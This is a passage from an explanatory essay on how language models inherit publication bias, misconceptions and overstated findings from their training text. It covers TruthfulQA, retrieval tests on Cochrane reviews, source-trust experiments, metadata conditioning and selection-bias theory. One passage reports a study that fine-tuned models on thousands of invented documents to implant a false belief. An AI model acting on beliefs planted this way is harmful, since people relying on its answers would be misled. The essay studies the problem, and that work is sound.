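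### Larger models and popular misconceptions

To test this view, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. Many concern cause and effect, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Others test whether a model treats fiction as fact. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

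| Size of GPT-3 (billions of internal numbers) | True answers | Informative answers | Answers both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 | 20% | 98% | 18% |

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. The best model result was 58%, by the largest GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthfulness. The instructions worked mainly by making it decline to answer more often, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

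The larger models gave more false answers partly because they gave more substantive answers, while "No comment" counted as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

Lin and colleagues also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage by dropping some questions that it consistently got right. This doesn't explain the whole trend. The largest model also scored worse than the smallest on the 380 questions that they had not filtered in this way, and a separate family of models, not used in the filtering, showed the same decline. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into simple trivia, larger models did better.

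Later models reversed the trend. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators reported in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Scores also seemed to improve with size among models that had only been pretrained, although the creators were less sure of this when models wrote their own answers. Models with further training did much better than pretrained models of the same general ability, which suggests that developers had taught them to be more truthful.

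The improvement among models with only pretraining is hard to explain on the inheritance view, because these models were still trained only to predict text. The mirror example leaves out the surrounding text. A model predicts what comes next in a particular document, and a physics textbook is much less likely than a book of omens to mention seven years of bad luck.

High scores on the multiple-choice version should be treated with some caution. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple program on six features of the answers, including their length and the number of negative words. It picked out true answers 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. True answers to questions about misconceptions often contain a "no" or a "not". The program's result shows that a model could score well without knowing the facts,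 but not that the leading models did so.

More importantly, people have published corrections of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues gave a source for every true answer, often a Wikipedia page. A model can therefore learn from its training text that breaking a mirror is harmless, but the text may contain no such correction for a useless herb whose failures nobody reported.

Weak evidence suggests that corrections matter. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, found that three models did better than 178 people in Spain on the widely debunked myth that screens cause autism, but worse on the myth that autistic people lack empathy. However, they compared the models' average level of agreement with the share of people who agreed, which are different quantities.

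A model can also copy an error from a text that describes it as an error. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested this with scientific papers on human biases such as loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Without a paper to read, ChatGPT gave losses only about 10% more weight than gains. Models that read about a bias tended to adopt it, even though the papers presented it as a departure from rational choice. The studies with the most irrational participants led to the least rational answers. Perhaps the models treated a paper about people's choices as a cue to answer as a person would.

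### A theorem about reading more papers

Lee applies the inheritance view to scientific papers but acknowledges having no experiment to support it. In *When More Evidence Hurts*, Sun and Guo (2026) present a theorem and an experiment on retrieval systems, in which software searches for relevant documents and a model bases its answer on them. The theorem concerns the simplest way of combining papers, which is to call a treatment beneficial if more than half of them report positive results.

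Sun and Guo assume that each retrieved paper is positive with probability ½ + *b*, whether or not the treatment works. The number *b* measures the bias. If the treatment is useless, the chance that a majority vote of *t* papers wrongly calls it beneficial is approximately

Φ(*b*√*t* / σ), where σ² = (½ + *b*)(½ − *b*),

and Φ(*z*) is the area under the bell curve to the left of *z*. As the number of papers grows, the share of positive ones settles closer to ½ + *b*, so it is less and less likely to fall below half by luck. With *b* = 0.1, σ is 0.49. Twenty papers give 0.1 × 4.47 / 0.49 = 0.91, and Φ(0.91) is about 82%.

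| Share of papers that are positive | Wrong verdict after 5 papers | After 20 papers | After 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (*b* = 0.02) | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| 60% (*b* = 0.1) | 68% | 82% | 98% |
| 70% (*b* = 0.2) | 84% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The formula ignores ties. If a 10–10 split counts as "no effect", the 82% falls to 76%. A majority vote of 20 reviews would almost certainly be wrong about the useless remedy with 81% positive reviews.

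Sun and Guo also simulated less idealized conditions. The error rate rose more slowly, from 59% to 70% over 20 papers, when successive papers tended to agree with each other. It rose to nearly 100% when the software extracted null findings with less confidence than positive ones, a condition they consider realistic.

The theorem's premise is very strong, though. If papers are equally likely to be positive whether or not the treatment works, no method of reading them could reveal whether it works. In practice, an effective treatment should produce more positive papers than a useless one, even if journals filter the results for both.

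Suppose that 90% of papers on effective treatments are positive, and 60% of papers on useless ones. A reader who went with the majority would approve nearly every useless treatment that had enough papers. But a reader who knew both percentages, and thought the treatment as likely to work as not, would approve it only if more than about 77% of the papers were positive. With 20 papers, this reader would be wrong about roughly 5% of useless treatments and 4% of effective ones, and with 100 papers would almost never be wrong. More papers lead to more errors only for readers who ignore the bias or don't know its size.

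### A test with Cochrane reviews

Sun and Guo used 140 questions based on reviews by Cochrane, which assesses the combined evidence from medical trials. According to the reviews, half of the treatments were beneficial and half had no effect. They compared Claude Sonnet without retrieval, the same kind of model given 10 abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and an agent that searched PubMed repeatedly and built a map of causes and effects.

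| Method | Beneficial treatments right | Ineffective treatments right |
|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 91.4% | 42.9% |
| Model with 10 abstracts | 95.7% | 31.4% |
| Agent, up to 20 searches | 82.9% | 40.0% |
| Agent with early stopping | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| Statistical correction for missing studies | 61.4% | 54.3% |

Without retrieval, the model was much better at recognizing treatments that work than treatments that don't, as the inheritance view predicts. Adding abstracts made this imbalance worse. Right answers on the 70 ineffective treatments fell from 30 to 22, a drop small enough that chance may explain some of it.

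The agent often changed a correct answer to a wrong one, especially for ineffective treatments. Of the ineffective treatments that it classified correctly at some point, it had 46.9% wrong by the twentieth search, compared with 10.0% of the beneficial ones.

But the results also contradict the theorem's premise. If all the model's wrong answers about ineffective treatments claimed a benefit, it called 57.1% of the ineffective treatments beneficial, compared with 91.4% of the treatments that worked. Its training texts must therefore have contained some information about which treatments work. Its rare negative answers were especially informative, because it gave them for 42.9% of the ineffective treatments but only 8.6% of the beneficial ones.

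The imbalance may have causes other than unpublished studies. The systems with retrieval read only abstracts, where authors tend to emphasize their positive findings. Some of the Cochrane labels may also be wrong. Sun and Guo note that Cochrane reviews can inherit publication bias, and some treatments labelled "no effect" may have a small benefit that the trials couldn't detect.

A system's design can also give it no way to record that a treatment failed. Sun and Guo tested KGARevion, a published system that checks a model's medical claims against a fixed database. The database can record that a drug treats a disease, should be avoided or has some association with it, but not that the drug has no effect. KGARevion classified 59 of the 70 ineffective treatments as beneficial.

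Early stopping ends the search when new papers no longer change the agent's conclusion much, or when a second program judges that the evidence is getting worse. It raised accuracy on ineffective treatments by about 21 percentage points and used about a third as many searches. But the agent still drew on the same biased literature, and stopping early doesn't reveal which papers are missing. Under the theorem's assumptions, even a single paper is misleading 60% of the time when *b* is 0.1.

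Early stopping may have worked partly because the agent concluded by default that a treatment had no effect. A similar system that made only one search got 98.6% of the ineffective treatments right but only 15.7% of the beneficial ones, because it rarely found enough evidence to conclude that anything worked. Overall, the agent with early stopping was right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model without retrieval (67.1%).

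### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, worries about what happens when AI systems do research based on this literature. Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful, minus the share that are true or that other researchers can replicate. For psychology, the figures are about 92% and 36%, so the gap is

0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

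Chauhan's rough estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. These numbers combine publication bias with other problems. If every finding in a literature were true but each had a 27% chance of replicating, as in the earlier 180-person example, counting only replicated findings as true would still produce a gap of 0.73.

Chauhan then argues that AI systems could widen the gap by retrieving mostly positive papers, summarizing them too confidently and favoring exciting claims when they evaluate the results. Chauhan multiplies the gap by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these three steps, a combined factor of 2.18. It is plausible that AI systems would widen the gap, but the 2.18 is an assumption, because Chauhan calls the multipliers first-order estimates and did not measure them in a working system. For psychology, the multiplied gap is 1.22. A difference between two shares cannot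 exceed 1, so Chauhan treats the result as an index.

A more concrete example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for later. Many early papers supported the theory, but a large replication across several laboratories found little evidence for it. An AI system that retrieved only the early papers could propose a new self-control program based on them without inventing any facts or citations. In this case the failed replication is public, so a better search could find it.

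Models don't always mention such corrections, though. Chauhan cites a study in which the older model GPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. None of the assessments mentioned the retractions or concerns.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

Chauhan bases the multiplier for confident summaries partly on Peters and Chin-Yee (2025). *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for three ways of broadening a claim: dropping limits on who the finding applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that particular doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. A model's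 summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

These are the shares of texts with at least one such broad claim, for 100 medical abstracts and some of the models' summaries of them:

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
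| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy usually made the problem worse. Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the originals, but this is limited reassurance because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made broad claims in 40% of its summaries. The figure for ChatGPT-4.5 was 41%, and its difference from the originals just reached significance.

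Some of these changes are minor, since "is associated with" is only slightly broader than "was associated with". But for 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts had written for doctors. Models also exaggerate in other tasks. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that when models stand in for participants in experiments, they often produce larger effects than people do.

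Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralize from scientists and journalists, who often do it too. They add that the tendency could come from later training, if the people who rate answers prefer confident and widely applicable ones. Later training seems to better explain the large differences between companies' models, since their pretraining texts probably overlap a great deal.

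Newer models may have a similar problem. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models including ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did. This may be because developers train models to treat scientific sources as reliable, to reduce misinformation. If this later training is responsible, models could exaggerate findings even after learning from a complete and balanced scientific record.

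## The view that models learn which texts to discount

A model can lower its penalty in pretraining by making different predictions depending on who wrote a text. Suppose that 750 of the 1,000 texts in the mirror example are from folklore websites, and 690 of those mention seven years of bad luck. The other 250 are science articles, and ten of those mention it. The superstition still appears in 70% of the texts overall, but a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text can give it a probability of 92% on the websites and 4% in the articles. This lowers the average penalty from 0.61 to 0.25.

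Developers usually pretrain models on a mix of unlabeled documents from many sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models therefore have to tell these sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

A model can predict text better by using some texts as evidence about others, and this could teach it who is right as well as what each kind of writer tends to say. An encyclopedia that dates a treaty to 1648 helps to predict history books, exam answers and museum labels, while an anonymous forum post that jokingly dates it to 1748 helps to predict very little. A model should therefore store the encyclopedia's date as a fact about the treaty, and the forum's date, if at all, as a fact about the forum. By extension, a model might learn how far each kind of text exaggerates and adjust for it, much as statisticians correct for unpublished studies.

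### Learning to trust a random tag

The main early evidence that models can do this comes from an experiment that first appeared in 2023. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion internal numbers, on facts about famous people. They replaced most of the people's names with meaningless aliases and proceeded in three steps:

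1. In the first round of training, the model read definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz stands for Cleopatra. The opening word is a tag, a random string that plays the part of a source. Separate texts gave questions and answers about xyz, for instance that xyz was a queen. With one tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition. With another, they never did, so a definition might identify abc as Socrates while the answers about abc described someone else.
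2. In the second round, the model read definitions of new aliases with both tags, but no questions or answers about them.
3. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases, treating every new definition as true.

The model answered better when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear. The second round did not reward this difference, since the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The tags were random strings, so the model must have learned in the first round which one to rely on.

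The effect first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in three other families of language models and in a network that recognizes images.

The researchers don't have a conclusive explanation, but one idea is that learning a reliable definition in the first round changes the model's parameters in a direction that also improves its answers. New definitions with the same tag then cause similarly useful changes. Their measurements supported this. They also tried to identify which tag had introduced an alias from the model's internal activity, but couldn't. This suggests that the model probably doesn't retrieve a definition's source and then use it to determine whether to rely on the definition.

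In a more direct test, the researchers asked the model for the name behind an alias. Oddly, it did better with definitions that carried a tag it had never seen before than with those that carried the reliable tag. Even if it had mainly learned to ignore the unreliable tag, it should have done equally well with the other two. When the researchers combined the two rounds of training, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

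A model can also rely too much on a source that is usually right. In another version, 95% of the alias definitions with the reliable tag were true, and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model absorbed the few false definitions with the reliable tag more than the few true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it was also trained on questions and answers that contradicted the false definitions. A model could likewise absorb false claims from a medical journal with a good record.

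### Choosing between two news sources

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which matched those from one of the two news sources. They then asked the model about the other 20, for which the training text included only the two conflicting descriptions.

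| Share of unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right three quarters of the time, the model followed it in 92% of its answers, so it did more than copy the proportion in its training text. But the model only had to recall a description, and early tests of whether it would act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

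*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as a search for an explanation. If the rest of the training text consistently agrees with TechNews, a good explanation is that TechNews is reliable, and the model can apply this to chatbots that the text covers less.

Both experiments used small artificial datasets and models that are now old. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used more realistic texts, fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Models' answers typically started to reflect the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed more. A false claim can therefore be harder to train into a model when it conflicts with what the model learned earlier. This effect would offer little protection against a useless remedy that sounds plausible.

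### Whether reliability carries over to new topics

A tag identifies a source exactly, but most web pages come from writers who are rare in or absent from the model's training data. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models deal with this by grouping writers. Truthful writers may share a formal style and agree on certain facts, so a model can learn a general "truthful persona" and recognize it in a new text. This could explain how models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones without labels.

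To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned an early chat model, Alpaca, on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, the benchmark of misconceptions. They then asked it other questions from the benchmark that shared no facts with these. An automatic grader found that the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, and human graders found a rise from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers reduced the share to 10% or less, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. This suggests that the model already contained many of the true answers and that the fine-tuning changed which kind of answer it gave.

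Part of the gain may be specific to TruthfulQA, where many of the answers are "no". On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic by invented writers. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning, so that a symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. In one version, some writers were truthful about nearly every symbol and others about almost none. When a new writer had been truthful about three symbols, the model predicted that the writer would be truthful about a fourth. In another version, each writer was truthful about some symbols and not others, and there was little overlap between writers in which symbols those were. The model then predicted that even the most truthful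 new writer would get the fourth symbol wrong, because the most similar writer in its training data had.

Models can therefore extend trust to new topics only if the same writers tend to be right about many things. This is a serious problem for reports of actions. Medical journals are far more reliable on anatomy and doses than forums are, but they can still leave out failed trials. A model that correctly learned to trust journals may trust them too much about how well a drug works. Many people who post about their recoveries are honest, so a model using a persona based on honesty wouldn't detect that the people who didn't recover never posted.

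### Labelling pretraining text with its source

If information about who wrote a text helps models, developers could add it to the training data. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well on ten standard tests as one trained in the usual way on 50% more text.

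The model also learned to associate web addresses with the quality of the text that follows them. When the researchers put the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, before common-sense questions, the model answered 53.6% correctly. With the address of a trivia website, it answered 60.9% correctly.

The model may have trained faster for some reason other than learning which websites to believe. The researchers got almost the same improvement when they labelled each document with a short topic, such as "technology leader biography", instead of its web address. They also got the same improvement when they replaced each address with a random string. That result is weaker evidence about the cause, because documents from the same website still shared a label, and the model could have learned which labels to trust, as Pythia did. The result with topics is harder to explain this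 way, though some topics, such as "gaming forum", also indicate the kind of source.

Two later studies by a partly overlapping team tried other labels. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that web addresses let a model reach the usual performance with 40% less text, but only on tests that included several worked examples. They couldn't reproduce the gain from the method used by Gao and colleagues, perhaps because they used different data and tests. Broad topics and rough scores for educational quality didn't help. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then made these labels more detailed, and both became useful. The table shows average test scores, which are comparable only within a column:

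| Label in front of each document | Gao and colleagues | *Beyond URLs* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 56.7 | 47.7 |
| Random string for each website | 56.7 | n/a |
| Detailed topic | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Broad topic | n/a | 46.7 |
| Detailed quality score | n/a | 47.3 |
| Rough quality score | n/a | 46.6 |

The amount of detail seems to matter most. Quality scores didn't help more than topics, though they should have if models were gaining mainly from judging reliability. However, the scores measured how educational a page was, and an educational page can be wrong.

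Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or that the labels may simply help it organize what it reads, without any knowledge of quality. The results for topics make the second explanation at least as plausible as the first. On TruthfulQA, the test most relevant to believing the right sources, the model trained with web addresses scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for ordinary training. That small difference may be due to chance, and a model trained on more text without addresses scored nearly as well (37.8%).

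### Which sources models believe in a prompt

Researchers can test discounting more directly by giving a model conflicting reports in its prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this with 13 open models from four families. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same invented person, place or product but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each answer, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much those probabilities changed. They presented every pair in both orders, since models often favor an answer because of its position.

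All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Most ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above named individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, all the models favored the social media user, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Using a different user's name for the second copy raised the shift only slightly, to 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government. The models were responding to repeated text much more than to the number of people who supported a claim. This is worrying because websites copy claims about popular remedies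 from one another without adding evidence from new patients.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it to consider credibility removed nearly 80% of the repetition effect. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so they might have done better if they could have compared the sources before answering.

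Despite the broad ranking, models can also fail to give reliable outlets more weight than unreliable ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After a model answered, the researchers told it that a real news outlet had reported a certain figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones only about as often as would be expected by chance. An outlet's popularity affected them roughly twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect.

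Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favoring reliable outlets. A model can rate a ministry as more trustworthy than a stranger and still be unable to tell which of two newspapers checks its facts. Asking the models to rate an outlet's reliability before answering improved some aspects of their judgment, so they may contain information about outlets that they don't normally use. A record of past performance may also help. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues showing that models can adjust their trust in other systems based on past interactions.

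### Spotting bad evidence and using it anyway

A source's reputation matters less if a model can check the evidence itself. Pradhan and Goley tested this in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps, then gave their own estimates. In some versions, an analyst described a sensible method but gave statistics that the method could not have produced.

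In one case, the analyst had data on 2,400 customers and reported a 95% confidence interval, the range likely to contain the true value, that was only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a retention rate of 75%, the correct width is about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 3.5 percentage points,

so the reported interval was nearly 60 times too narrow. When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. They were much worse at spotting the impossible statistics in the marketing example, which required more specialized knowledge.

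In the conversation, adding valid statistics to the description of a method moved the models' estimates further towards the analyst's. Adding impossible statistics had about 74% of that effect, averaged across the three subjects. Some models noticed the problem and followed the analyst anyway. In one trial, the analyst put retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at around 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, but still estimated 52–55%.

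Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that this produced blanket scepticism, because every model that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging than that conclusion. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the analyst's estimate, the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, but its reliance on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. Claude Opus 4.5 also became better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. Such a checklist is unrealistic, though, because whoever writes it must already know what is wrong with the evidence.

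Pradhan and Goley suggest that the problem comes from the training text. Technical language is a good sign of quality in published writing, so models learn to trust it. Published statistics are nearly always consistent with the method that produced them, so training does little to teach models to check for consistency. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the view that models learn to discount only what other texts in their training expose as unreliable.

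### A bias that every source shares

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used questions and answers to show which tag was unreliable, and Berglund and colleagues used unsourced descriptions to show which source was unreliable. In both cases, "reliable" meant agreeing with the rest of the training text. If most of the unsourced descriptions had matched BusinessNews, GPT-3 would presumably have followed BusinessNews, regardless of which source was accurate.

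Judging sources by how well they agree with one another could make a biased record worse. Suppose a model is trained on texts about 100 remedies, of which 50 work. Forums and magazines both get their reports mainly from people who recovered, and both recommend the same 90 remedies, including all 50 that work. A registry of complete trial results correctly lists only the 50. The forums and magazines agree with each other about all 100 remedies, but the registry agrees with them about only 60, which are the 50 that work and the 10 that no source recommends. The model would therefore give the registry the least weight.

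Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could seem well supported just because they are widespread. Later experiments with consistent falsehoods confirm that errors following a single rule are especially hard to detect by comparing texts.

A few trustworthy checks might still help a model judge many other texts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model could use a few fact-checked statements to work out which writers are truthful in general. Something similar could work for missing results. A model that had read the regulator's files on the older antidepressants, as well as the journal articles, could learn how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefits. It could then lower its estimates of the benefits of other drugs whose files it had never seen. None of these experiments tested whether models do this.

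Even if a model did, its correction would be right elsewhere only if the filter were equally strong there, and it often isn't. The ratio seemed to be about 35 for the Atkins diet reviews but only about 1.8 for the fertility pills. If a model learned the ratio from the diet reviews and applied it to the pills, it would estimate that about 3% of the women who took them conceived in the first cycle, far below the 38% in the German study.

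## The view that missing outcomes must be supplied from outside

A model that applied the diet ratio to the fertility pills could read every review of them without discovering its mistake, because the reviews don't show how many women took the pills and didn't conceive. According to the third view, this problem is general. If the record fits several answers, even a cleverer reader can't tell which is right, so someone has to supply the missing outcomes.

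### Two remedies with the same reviews

The useless remedy had 81% positive reports because users who recovered were ten times as likely to post as those who didn't. Now suppose that the remedy works, raising the recovery rate from 30% to 60%, and that users who don't recover are more likely to post than before.

| | Useless remedy | Effective remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 |
| Users who recover | 30 | 60 |
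| Chance that a recovered user posts | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that another user posts | 5% | 17.5% |
| Reports of recovery | 15 | 30 |
| Reports of failure | 3.5 | 7 |
| Share of reports that are positive | 81% | 81% |

The effective remedy has twice as many reports, but the useless one would have just as many if 200 people took it. In both cases, a model would be trained on the same 30 reports of recovery and 7 of failure, so it would give the same answer. If it put the recovery rate at 45%, it would be wrong by 15 percentage points either way, and any other answer would be further off in one of the two cases.

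Knowing that exactly 100 people took the remedy would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't determine the recovery rate in general. With 100 users, 15 reports of recovery and 3.5 of failure, the true rate could be anything from 15% to 96.5%, depending on what happened to the people who didn't post. A count of the planes that set out was enough for Wald because he could assume that every missing plane had the same outcome. Readers of reviews can't assume that, so they need either everyone's outcome or some knowledge of the reporting rates. The ratio between the reporting rates for recoveries and failures is enough, even without the number of users.

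### When readers can undo the filter

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) turns this kind of example into a general test, which the two remedies fail. It defines a success rate as recoverable if any two possible worlds that produce the same records and fit the same assumptions about what influences what also have the same success rate.

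They proved that the records alone are enough only if, among people who took the same action, the outcome doesn't affect who gets recorded. The action can affect who gets recorded without causing a problem. If herb users were ten times as likely to post as people who took nothing, but recovery made no difference to who posted, the recovery rate in each group would still be correct. When the outcome does affect who gets recorded, no method can guarantee the right answer without further information or assumptions, however many records there are. Assigning treatments at random doesn't help, because the selection happens after treatment.

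The proof for the simplest case uses an action that succeeds half the time. If people record its successes with probability α and its failures with probability β, the share of successes in the record is α/(α + β). A second action that succeeds at that rate, with no filter, would leave the same record. With the useless remedy's reporting rates of 50% for successes and 5% for failures, a treatment that works half the time would look like an unfiltered one that works 91% of the time.

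Outside information can solve the problem if some third factor explains the link between the outcome and who gets recorded. Suppose that half of a remedy's 100 users are young. Young users recover 80% of the time and older ones 20%, and 40% of the young users post but only 4% of the older ones, whether or not they recover. There will be 20 posts by young people and two by older people, and about 75% of all the posts will report a recovery, although the true rate is 50%. But the recovery rate within each age group is correct, so a reader who learns the users' ages from sales records can weight the groups properly:

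0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

In general, Bareinboim and colleagues write this as

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *c*, recorded) × P(*c* | *x*),

where *x* is the action, *y* the outcome and *c* the third factor, and the sum runs over all its values. The first term comes from the biased record and the second from an unbiased source. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) combines biased results with outside data in a similar way for experiments. Neither approach would rescue the original remedy reviews, because people posted them precisely because they had recovered, and no information about age or income removes that link.

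Even then, if the chance of being recorded depends only on the outcome, the record still gives the correct odds ratio, which is the odds of recovery with the treatment divided by the odds without it. If people who took nothing posted as readily as the herb's users, they too would produce 15 reports of recovery and 3.5 of failure, and a reader could conclude that the herb was useless without learning how many people recovered. Medical researchers rely on this when they compare the past habits of sick and healthy people. The comparison doesn't work for the herb because people who took nothing don't post.

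The other option is to make stronger assumptions. Economists who study women's pay, for instance, see wages only for women who have jobs. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) concludes that in a standard model of this problem, nothing can correct the bias without assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships. James Heckman's correction assumes straight-line relationships and errors that follow a bell curve. If those assumptions are wrong, the corrected figure may be wrong too, and the recorded data may not reveal the error.

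### Complete lists of attempts

The most direct remedy is to list every attempt before anyone knows how it will turn out. Medical trial registries do this, and US law requires many sponsors to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing a trial.

Many companies and researchers don't report trial results even when the law requires it. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers, even after leaving out early safety trials. In March 2026 the agency reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to report their results. It has also sent formal notices, most recently to two companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). In Europe, only 48% of trials post their results by the legal deadline (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*). In July, the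 European Medicines Agency announced measures to improve reporting, after 20 health groups had urged it to act (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*).

These figures cover trials with a legal duty to report. Ahmad looked at older, closed studies across all of ClinicalTrials.gov, many of which have no such duty, and found that 77% of those from 2021 to 2024 had posted no results after at least two years. Sponsors publish results more often when a regulator is waiting for a particular trial. RAPS's *Study* describes 76 completed trials that companies had agreed or been ordered to run on drugs already on the market, of which 67 had published results. Even among these, safety trials were published less often than effectiveness trials (75% against 94%).

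A registry with gaps is much better than no registry, because readers can see how much is missing. Suppose that 100 trials are registered, 70 post results and 42 of those are positive. The positive share is 60% among the posted results. Among all 100 trials, it is between 42%, if none of the missing trials were positive, and 72%, if all of them were. If only 23 trials post results and 14 are positive, the range widens to between 14% and 91%. Without the registry, a reader wouldn't know that any trials were missing and couldn't calculate a range.

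The true figure depends on why results are missing. The FDA says that companies often hold back negative results, but its 29.6% doesn't show how the missing trials turned out. When Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues tracked down missing results in economics, they found that these were null about as often as the public ones.

Chauhan wants something similar for AI systems that do research: a database of null results in a standard format, with each study's hypothesis, method, effect size and margin of error. Better search can't replace it, because a search can't find a result that nobody entered. Chauhan also proposes that researchers disclose what share of the findings in a system's database are negative, and gives 8% as an example for an imaginary chemistry system. But a database with 8% failures is representative only if about 8% of attempts fail, so the disclosure would also need to include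 a complete list of attempts.

Registries also cover only formal studies. Nobody registers a plan to drink herbal tea for a bad back.

### Training on failures

Most chemists have notebooks full of reactions that didn't work, but they rarely publish these failures. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* calls for a change of culture, helped by electronic notebooks that store every result in the same format.

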